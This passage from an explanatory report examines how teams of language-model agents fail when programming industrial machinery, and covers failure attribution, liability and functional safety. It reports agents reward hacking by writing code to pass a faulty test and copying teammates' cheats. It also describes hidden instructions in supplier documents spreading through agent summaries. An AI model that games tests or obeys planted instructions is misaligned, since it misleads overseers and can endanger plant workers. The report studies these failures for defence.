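| Debate | Agents settle early on a plausible wrong answer | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | Different views collapse into one | 0.181 | $0.10 |

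With forced consensus, agents revised their estimates until these differed by no more than five percentage points or three rounds were complete. This layout did worst, and it was also the worst at telling events that happened from events that didn't, as the researchers had predicted. The orchestrator's calibration was among the poorest, although they had expected it to give well-calibrated probabilities.

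None of the differences between layouts is statistically significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that testing the forced-consensus result would take about 500 questions. Together with the debates, that result is still a reason to be wary of stopping as soon as all agents agree. An orchestrator could instead record which agents disagreed and why, and send the question about the gripper signal to an engineer.

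### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy one another's bad practice. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

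Teams of agents shared a file of their members' earlier submissions, and an automatic check labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Being in a team was not enough to cause the cheating. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated, which Vaid traced to a sentence in their instructions explaining that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members who had an empty file and didn't read it.

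Rejecting cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the file also cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the file contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning once the system had accepted the cheat.

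Cheating could carry over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. A fresh agent that received only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved to a second problem, no agent cheated.

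A bad test could put an engineering team in the same situation. Suppose a test for the gripper cell wrongly requires the lift to rise half a second after the close command. A correct program waits for the part and fails the test when the gripper is slow. If one agent puts the timer back and the gate accepts the program, the agents programming forty similar cells may copy it. A gate that only checks the log for a passed test would not detect the problem. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then.

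The study doesn't show how often this would happen in a real engineering team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work could not pass. About 80% of the agents ran the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Changing the model was therefore enough to prevent this failure, which counts against the strongest reading of the conjecture by Cemri and colleagues. The ranking of models may not be stable, though, since another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

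### Shared machines, old data and endless loops

In a plant, agents can also interfere with one another through the equipment. Suppose several cells share one lift. An agent reads that the lift is free, takes four seconds to decide what to do, as agents did in Köhle and colleagues' prototype, and then sends its command. If other agents take the lift once a minute on average, at random times, the chance that one of them has done so in the meantime is

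1 − e^(−4/60) ≈ 6%

Every agent acted sensibly on what it had read. The PLC can prevent the conflict by checking that the lift is free and reserving it in a single step, so that the second request fails.

Reservations can also cause deadlock, where one agent holds a gripper and waits for the lift while another holds the lift and waits for the gripper. Bussmann and Schild proved that their machines could never deadlock in this way. An engineer can guarantee the same for agents built on language models by programming the PLC to accept reservations only in a set order, such as gripper before lift.

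The four-second delay is a mild case of stale data. An agent's notes may still give the gripper's closing time as 0.4 seconds months after wear has slowed it to 0.6. In a team, each agent may have a copy of a different age, and a summary from one agent to another often leaves out the measurement date. Dating every reading helps, as does requiring each agent to read the value again just before it acts.

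Endless loops are common in agent teams. Repeated steps are the largest category in MAST, and in the growing teams that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents sometimes kept asking one another for information and never submitted anything. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems, which includes runaway loops and unlimited retries. Limiting each agent's attempts separately may not be enough. If an orchestrator tries a job three times, the agent it calls makes three attempts each time, and the agent's tool tries three times per attempt, one fault can cause 27 tool calls. The limit should therefore apply to the whole job.

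### Malicious instructions

An attacker can hide an instruction in text that an agent reads, such as a supplier's document or a maintenance note. A single agent might follow it. In a team, the agent might also include it in a summary, which the next agent may trust because it came from another agent in the team. The instruction can then reach an agent that has access to the machinery but never saw the original document.

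*LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring agent teams, connects such attacks with several of MAST's failure modes. An affected agent may drift from its task, withhold information or ignore what other agents tell it. These signs also appear in teams that haven't been attacked, so they don't prove an attack. A company can limit the damage by treating outside text as information and never as instructions, giving each agent only the permissions it needs, and keeping safety limits in the PLC, where no message between agents can change them.

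### Signs of failure

Some failures depend on agents having different roles. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a method that derives a list of failures from a system's own traces. The method identified 13 role-specific types in a team with distinct roles and none in a simpler solver-and-checker arrangement. Other failures also occur in single-task systems, but usually spread less far there.

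| Failure | Visible sign | Can a single-task system have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result from one stage | The next check fails, or somebody notices an odd value | Yes |
| Context lost at a handoff | A later stage uses a meaning or value that isn't in the requirements | Yes, though the engineer who carries the result may notice |
| Not asking the agent that knows | A report lists a document as missing when another agent has it | No, but an engineer can make the same mistake |
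| Unchecked claim | Several records repeat a fact that has only one source | Yes, because a tool also trusts its input |
| Agreement on a wrong answer | Disagreement disappears without new evidence | No |
| Spread of cheating | Several programs pass a test with the same trick | No; an AI tool can cheat, but it has no teammates to copy |
| Lapsed or widened permission | An action falls outside the dates or limits of its approval | Yes, if nobody updates the tool's settings |
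| Conflicting commands | Two jobs command the same machine at once | Yes, if two tools control the machine without a shared lock |
| Stale plant data | A decision ignores a change that came before it | Yes |
| Endless loop | Messages or steps repeat, and costs rise without a new result | Only within the tool's own retries |
| Malicious instruction passed on | An agent leaves its task or withholds information after reading outside text | In part; a tool that reads text may obey it, but has no other agent to pass it to |

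## Tracing a failure to the stage that caused it

The agent whose work visibly fails is often not the one that made the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a conventional program stops with an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a bad decision and carry on, and the consequences may appear only many steps later. Ganguly and colleagues found that later agents can introduce errors of their own, so the first agent in the chain isn't always the source.

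Research on tracing failures compares different methods of analysing agents' traces, but doesn't compare these methods with tracing a fault through single-task tools. Most of the test cases are web research questions, not engineering jobs.

### A dropped part

Suppose the gripper's manual states that the "gripper closed" signal turns on when the jaws stop moving. The jaws then need another 0.2 seconds to build up enough force to hold the part.

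1. The requirements agent reads the manual and writes "gripper closed: part held" in its summary.
2. The programming agent makes the lift wait for that signal.
3. The simulation agent works from the same summary, so its virtual gripper sends the signal only when it holds the part.
4. The testing agent tries fast and slow grippers in the simulation, and every test passes.
5. The reviewing agent compares the program with the summary and approves it.
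6. At commissioning, the real lift rises as soon as the jaws stop moving, and the part slips out.

An engineer can find out why the part fell by working backwards and checking at each stage whether the output was right for the input. The PLC's log shows the lift rising after the signal, as the program requires. The program is right if the signal means "part held", but the summary doesn't match the manual. The mistake therefore entered at step 1, although somebody watching the part fall would probably suspect the gripper.

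To trace a failure, the engineer needs a record of what each agent received as well as what it wrote. If the company saved only what the agents wrote, nobody could tell whether the requirements agent misread the manual or never received it. A search tool might have returned the manual for a different gripper, in which case the agent summarized its input correctly and the search was at fault.

### The decisive error

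Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with one agent's mistake at step t corrected. Everything before t stays the same, and the later steps adapt to the correction. The mistake is decisive if

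Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Several steps can meet this condition. The part would have stayed in the gripper if the summary had been right, or if either the programming agent or the reviewing agent had checked the manual. A realistic simulation would also have made the tests fail, which would probably have led to a repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues count the earliest decisive error as the cause, which here is the error in the summary.

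*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it. This rule traces the dropped part to the reviewing agent, if that agent's job included checking signals against the manual. A company would want both answers, since it has to correct the summary and fix the review that let it through.

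Even experts often disagree about the cause of a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from an analyst who thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Experts may disagree less in engineering when a manual settles what a signal means, but they would still have to judge who should have checked the manual.

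### Finding the step automatically

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. One system is a hand-built team of five agents, and software assembled the others for particular questions. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

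The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same agents and steps in three ways. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choose the half that contains the mistake, and repeat | 40.5% | 13.6% |
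| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything at once helped the model compare the agents, but it then found the exact step less often than it would have by guessing. Even the best method for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing. In the dropped-part case, a model reading in order would probably pass over "gripper closed: part held", because nothing about it looks wrong without the manual.

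Binary search works well in ordinary debugging because an engineer can run a test at each midpoint. A model that only reads the trace has to judge which half contains the error. Narrowing a 64-step trace to one step takes six of these judgements, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time.

The methods were more useful for approximate answers. On the hand-built system, the method that read the whole trace came within five steps of the correct step in 43% of cases. All three methods also identified the agent responsible for the most failures in that system. A company with many failed runs could use this to learn which agent to improve first, even if it can't trust the result for any single run.

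### The best results of 2026

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, found the right step in 46.7% of the Who&When failures and the right agent in 66.3%, using the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Their software starts from the final result and works back through handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in the trace. It gives the model the linked steps in detail and a brief overview of the rest. In the case of the dropped part, the signal's name might link the program to the summary.

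A newer model alone doesn't explain the improvement. When GLM-5.3-Flash simply read the whole trace, it found the right step in only 9.8% of cases. An earlier method that guides the model's reasoning raised this to 40.8%. Luo and colleagues' method found the right step in four more of the 184 failures than the next best method, which scored 44.6%.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small network to score each step from a language model's internal activations as the model processes the trace. The network identified the correct step in 45.4% of failures in the automatically assembled systems and 33.3% in the hand-built one. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a much simpler program that ranks steps by their words and short sequences of letters. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 much longer failures and tested a method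 that also uses handoffs.

Success depends heavily on the test:

| Benchmark | How the researchers know the cause | Average steps per run | Method | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Experts labelled it | 22 | Luo and colleagues | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues | Experts labelled it | 27 | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | People labelled it | 156 | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 24.1% |
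| Who&When Pro | They planted the error | 6 | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

A company shouldn't expect 90% accuracy on its own failures. The runs in Who&When Pro are so short that a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. In addition, a program that looks only at wording succeeds, which suggests that planted errors may be recognisable by how they are written.

Failures in long engineering jobs are probably more like those in LongRCA Bench, where the cause was typically 48 recorded steps before the end. Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In the hand-built system that Who&When also uses, Chen and colleagues correctly identified the step that caused the failure for 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run and 52% of those that began in the last third.

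A shortlist of likely steps could still save an engineer time. For one of the systems in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues ranked the right step first in 36% of failures but among the top five in 78%. It is less clear that these methods lead to better repairs, because Luo and colleagues have yet to correct the steps they identified and rerun the systems.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

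An engineer can test a suspected cause directly by replay, which means restoring the run to an earlier step, changing that step and letting the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this evidence is necessary because a finished transcript doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. When Chen and colleagues added replay to their best method of analysing traces, its accuracy in identifying the exact step responsible rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more failures out of 220.

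One successful replay is weak evidence that a correction worked, because agents can give different results even when nothing has changed. If half of all unchanged reruns would succeed, a correction that makes no difference would appear to work half the time. Five successes in a row would happen by luck about 3% of the time. The engineer therefore needs several replays with the correction and several without it.

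*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the model repeat a decision many times and measures how often the run still fails. Redoing an early step also means redoing everything after it, so even a harmless early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the failure rate. This step is the last chance to rescue the run, and it may come well after the earliest decisive error.

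Shah's program can also divide the blame when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the part drops only if the programming agent and the reviewing agent both misread the signal, and each would do so 30% of the time if it decided again. The part always drops if both mistakes are kept, 30% of the time if one agent decides again, and 9% of the time if both do. Keeping the programming agent's mistake therefore adds 21 percentage points if the reviewing agent decides again, and 70 if the reviewing agent's mistake is kept too. The average of these, called the Shapley value, is 45.5 points. The reviewing agent gets the same share, and the two shares add up to the 91-point difference between 9% and 100%. In an artificial example with these proportions, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases.

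### Why replay is difficult

Shah explains that a hosted model's output can vary for the same input even with its randomness setting at zero, because small rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. A model on the company's own computer can reproduce its output exactly if it handles one request at a time from a fixed random seed.

The saved state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They continued from each state with a fixed program instead of a language model and compared the result with the original run. The saved states looked identical to the originals, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. They had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once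 they restored it, all 24 matched.

The restored copies had matched one another, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem. An engineer should first replay a run unchanged and check that it matches the original.

*DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes by intervening and rerunning from a checkpoint. Adding checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable engineering work. Restoring a plant to an earlier state is even harder, since a dropped part may have bent a gripper jaw. Shah's method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, so an engineer would normally replay the job in a simulation. But the simulated gripper in this case contains the same mistake as the program, so the faulty program will appear to work in the replay until someone corrects the simulation.

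### Asking the agent why

When asked why it wrote "part held", the requirements agent generates an answer from whatever is in its context, not from a record of how it made the decision. The answer might be that it followed the manual, because such facts usually come from there, even if the agent never received the manual.

The reasoning an agent writes down as it works isn't reliable either. In the MAST traces, agents sometimes acted against it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw the same wrong claim, presented either as their own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from elsewhere. An agent may therefore miss a mistake in its own account that it would notice in another's. Its explanation can suggest where to look, but the engineer should check it against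 the record.

### What to record

Chen and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps in tracing a failure. With full traces, their best method without replay found the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 23% with the inputs but without the agents' configuration and the system's design, to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% with only the agents' outputs. The researchers also judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset, because it omits the inputs.

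*LumiMAS* logs when each agent starts and finishes, along with every model call and tool use. These logs show the order of events inside the team. An engineering record also has to cover files and machinery, which can change without any action by an agent.

| Record | Contents | Question about the dropped part |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, prompt, tools and settings at each step | Did a recent change affect how the agent reads manuals? |
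| Handoffs | Everything each agent received and produced, including the revision of each document | Did the requirements agent have the right manual? |
| Checks | The test inputs, results, simulation version and exact file tested | Is the program that passed the one on the PLC? |
| Approvals | Who or what approved which file, when, and on what information | Did the reviewing agent see the manual, or only the summary? |
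| Plant state | Sensor signals, commands, equipment settings and known wear, all with times | Did the lift move before the jaws had built up enough force? |

A hash identifies the program that passed a test more reliably than a file name, because somebody may edit the file and keep the name. The hash is a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, so almost any edit changes it. SemaPLC's rule that an edit cancels earlier passes also depends on knowing which version passed. The clocks behind the logs have to agree too. If the PLC's clock and the pressure sensor's clock differ by half a second, engineers can't use their logs to study a delay of 0.2 seconds.

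Ordinary software should write this record as the work happens, so the record doesn't depend on the agents' reports. The company may also need it to determine who is legally responsible for a failure.

### Tracing faults through single-task tools

A chain of five single-task tools has only four handoffs to check, whereas a team of agents may exchange dozens of messages within one stage. Many conventional tools also give the same output for the same input, so an engineer can rerun the compiler or the simulator on the saved files and see what happened.

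Handoffs between people are often harder to reconstruct than those between agents, whose messages are easier to save in full because they already pass through software. The engineer who connects the program to the simulation might ask a colleague what "gripper closed" means, hear "part held", and write nothing down. A year later, the program and the simulation would agree with each other, and the files would contain no sign of where the mistake came from. The colleague may have left or remember the conversation differently. A company that keeps engineers at the handoffs can reduce this disadvantage by having them note what each signal means and where they found that meaning.

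## Who is responsible for the result

Finding the step that caused a failure still leaves open who should have prevented it, who must pay for the damage and who can explain it. When engineers manage the handoffs between single-task tools, the same few people can usually answer all three questions. With coordinated agents, each answer may involve a different company. This comparison is based on how contracts, laws and safety standards work, because the experiments on agents measure success and cost, not accountability.

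### An accident in the gripper cell

Suppose a system integrator, a company that builds production lines from other firms' machines, delivers the gripper cell in spring 2027. Its program makes the lift wait for a pressure switch that confirms the jaws are holding the part. That summer, the plant operator subscribes to a platform whose agents improve PLC programs. The platform's vendor built it on another company's language model. Then, in the autumn:

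1. The plant operator asks the agents to shorten the cell's working cycle.
2. A recent platform update has shortened the summaries that agents send one another. The summary of the gripper's manual now omits the 0.2 seconds that the jaws need to build up force after they close.
3. The programming agent makes the lift start on the "gripper closed" signal, which comes 0.2 seconds before the pressure switch.
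4. The reviewing agent accepts the change. An engineer at the plant confirms it on a screen that reads "cycle time reduced, all tests passed".
5. A part slips out as the lift rises. It breaks the hand of a technician who is reaching through an opening under the lift to clear a jam.

| Party | Part in the accident | Duty to prevent it | Does it pay? | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Let agents change the program | Keep the workplace safe | Usually, through accident insurance | The approvals and the PLC's log |
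| System integrator | Left the opening under the lift | Deliver a cell that is safe as a whole | If the cell was defective | The risk assessment and the original program |
| Platform vendor | Shortened the summaries | Supply safe software and updates | If the platform was defective | The agents' messages and versions |
| Model provider | Supplied the model that chose the wrong signal | Document what the model can and can't do | If the model was a defective component | The model's version, but no reliable reason for its choice |
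| Approving engineer | Confirmed the change | Take reasonable care | Rarely in person | What the screen showed |

All five contributed to the accident, so cause alone doesn't identify one responsible party. The integrator had a duty even though it did nothing that autumn, and a company can have to pay even if it wasn't careless. The ability to explain the accident is the most divided, because nobody in the table has the whole record.

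The agents can't take on any of this responsibility. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgement, describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

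### What specifications, tests and signatures settle

In a conventional project, the specification sets out what the supplier must deliver. If it requires a lift to wait for a pressure switch and the program uses another signal, the supplier is at fault. The customer then runs an acceptance test on the finished production cell under agreed conditions. The test establishes which version the customer accepted and when. From then on, the customer runs the cell and the supplier is responsible for defects that were already there. At each stage, an engineer also signs for a particular drawing or file, which identifies who was responsible for reading it.

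Some requirements in the specification, such as "no part may fall", still apply however the agents reach their result. But nobody agreed in advance that one agent would summarise the manual for another, so no contract specifies what the summary must contain. The acceptance test loses more of its value than the specification does, because the program that passed in spring is not the one running in autumn. Likewise, if an engineer signs for the interface between gripper and lift and an agent revises it the next day, the signature covers a file that the machine no longer uses.

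These problems come mainly from letting agents change a machine after delivery. If the integrator uses agents only to prepare the program, then freezes and tests it, responsibility hardly changes, and the integrator answers for the program as if its own staff had written it. This is another reason to use agents before production starts, as Köhle and colleagues suggest.

### European rules and their dates

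Three European laws bear on the accident, and all of them are changing.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
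| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes one manufacturer responsible for the whole machine. Machines that work together under common control count as a single machine, so the integrator who combines the gripper, the lift and the PLC is normally the manufacturer. A plant that builds a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those that arise when the parts interact, and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. This declaration makes the manufacturer responsible for compliance, whoever supplied the components.

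Those requirements apply whether a person or an agent wrote the program. Errors in the control logic must not create a hazard, and a workpiece the machine is holding must not fall. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and a log of the safety software's versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

Somebody other than the original manufacturer takes over these duties by making a "substantial modification". The modification can be purely digital, but it has to meet three conditions:

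- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary, either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change must assess the affected machinery again and declare that it complies.

In the gripper cell, responsibility largely depends on whether the opening under the lift needed a guard from the start. If the integrator could justify leaving it open because the pressure switch made a dropped part very unlikely, then the agents' change made a guard necessary, and the plant operator may have become the manufacturer without noticing. If the opening always needed a guard, the integrator broke its own duty, and the agents' change may not count as substantial. The change would also not count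 as substantial if the integrator had sold the cell as one that agents would keep improving, because such changes would be planned. The Machinery Regulation's introduction states that the original risk assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer foresees.

The definition also refers to a single modification, so agents that make dozens of small changes a month could raise the risk considerably even if no one change requires a new guard. A plant operator would be wise to compare the current program with the one in the integrator's risk assessment, not only with the previous version.

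### Who compensates the technician

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summer survey of the 27 member states, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished the national laws implementing it. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

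The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The technician could therefore claim against the integrator for the cell, the vendor for the platform, and perhaps the model provider for a defective component. If several are liable, the technician can demand the full amount from any one, which can then seek contributions from the others. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it wasn't at fault, so the vendor can't simply refer the technician to the model provider.

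An injured technician would struggle to prove which of several agents went wrong. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, in an understandable form where appropriate. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that companies can rebut these presumptions. A vendor can do this much more easily if it has kept its agents' messages.

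Januschewsky points out that a manufacturer can be liable after sale for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software. So the update that shortened the agents' summaries could make the vendor liable even if the platform had no defect when the plant operator subscribed.

The directive doesn't cover the plant's bent gripper or lost production, so contracts usually determine who bears those costs. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, and a platform vendor could try to do the same. In many countries, accident insurance pays the technician first, and national law limits claims against the employer. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturers.

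Claims based on carelessness still follow national law. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made them easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over reviving such rules.

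### The AI Act after the July changes

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and originally it would have applied to AI in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine almost entirely under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements there, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the effect will depend on what these additions contain.

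It is unclear whether the agents in the gripper cell would be high-risk. A system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only optimises performance and has no bearing on safety. The agents were meant to save 0.2 seconds, but their mistake broke a hand. Even if they were a safety component, an AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It doesn't define that phrase, which leaves doubt about whether it covers a language model that stays fixed between updates.

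The July changes also leave a gap when there are several suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That article no longer applies to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, and it isn't on the list of provisions the Commission must carry over. An integrator that wants to know when a vendor changes its agents' summaries should therefore make notification a term of the contract.

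Changing a high-risk system after sale can bring new duties if the system remains directly under the AI Act, as some of those that run power or water networks do. A system on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly. Separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, require the model provider to give documentation to companies that build on the model, but not to check how those companies' agents operate equipment such as a gripper.

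### The position in the United States

American law puts more of the duty on the employer. Federal workplace rules require employers to guard dangerous machinery, and the US has no general equivalent of the European manufacturer's declaration. The technician would normally receive workers' compensation under state law without proving fault, but usually couldn't sue the employer as well.

The technician could still sue the integrator or the vendor. Product liability is mostly state law, and in many states a person who challenges a design has to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. Here, keeping the pressure switch would be an obvious one. Whether software counts as a product is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

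American courts have no general counterpart to the European presumption for technically complex products, but they let each side demand far more documents from the other before trial than most European systems do. A complete trace could therefore matter even more in an American case.

### What a safety function has to achieve

In IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, a safety function is something a control system does to keep a particular risk acceptably low. One example is stopping a lift when somebody opens a guard. Designers work out how much the function must reduce the risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that act only occasionally, the probability of failure on demand must be below 10% at SIL 1, 1% at SIL 2, 0.1% at SIL 3 and 0.01% at SIL 4.

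Demonstrating figures like these takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a function fails on fewer than 1% of demands, an engineer needs about 300 demands in a row without a failure. For 0.1%, the engineer needs about 3,000. Even if GPT-5-mini's 70 correct readings in the chemical test had been independent, they would support only a failure rate below about 4% at the same confidence.

IEC 61508 also requires more than testing. Its failure probabilities describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Software mistakes come from the specification or the design, so for software the standard requires a controlled development process. Engineers specify the function, trace the design back to the specification, test it with a rigour that rises with the SIL, and analyse the effect of every change before they make it. A language model fits this process badly because nobody can trace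 its answers to a specification, and the provider may replace it with a new version. For software at SIL 2 and above, the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) offers guidance on combining AI with functional safety. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that helps to develop one, AI outside it that could still affect it, and AI that designers have separated from it well enough to prevent any effect. Agents that write the program for the guard switch would be development tools. Agents that speed up the gripper are outside the safety function, but could affect it if the designer hasn't separated the two well enough. ISO and IEC have since worked on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification with actual requirements.

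A conventional safety layer is useful mainly because it is separate from the agents. In the gripper cell, the integrator could put a guard over the opening, with a switch that cuts power to the lift whenever somebody opens the guard. Suppose the agents' program would move the lift dangerously one in ten times the guard is opened, and the switch circuit fails one in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the technician is in danger one in 10,000 times. If the agents can also edit the circuit's program, one misreading could cause both failures, and the risk could rise to one in ten.

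Such a layer is small and rarely changes, so engineers can assess it once instead of each time an agent revises the gripper program. The layer also strengthens the argument that a failure by the agents would not endanger anyone, which affects whether they count as high-risk.

The layer protects only against hazards somebody has identified, and it does nothing for product quality. If it stops the machine too often, workers will be tempted to bypass it. Emergency stop buttons don't replace it, since the Machinery Regulation allows them only as a backup to other protection.

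### The case for human approval

An engineer who approves a change can know things that aren't in the agents' record. Li and colleagues show formally that if two situations leave the same record but only one is acceptable, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly, and adding monitors doesn't help. One example is the summary "gripper closed: part held", which an engineer could judge if they had seen the jaws close on a part or looked up the manual.

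This is a reason to use outside information more than a reason to use people, because a pressure switch also supplies it. Li and colleagues accept that companies can automate many checks. They reserve for people the authority to set and revise the goal, and final sign-off where the rules require an accountable person, for example when safety-critical engineering work is released. Shortening the cycle was a legitimate goal, but somebody with authority had to decide how much risk it was worth.

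### Why approvers miss errors

Agents can propose more changes than one approver can review carefully. If they propose three changes a day for each of forty cells, an engineer working eight hours has four minutes to review each change. Experts needed 27 minutes to trace each failure in the Who&When dataset, and at that rate, reviewing one day's changes would take 54 hours.

Approvers also become less alert when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If engineers behaved the same way, reducing the agents' share of faulty programs from 10% to 1% would cut the faults they missed from 16 to 3 per 1,000 programs, a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold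 one. Reading a program is very different from searching an image, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A confident suggestion can mislead experts as well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

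Li and colleagues cite the case of a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media. Readers could not detect it from the text alone and had to look up the judgment.

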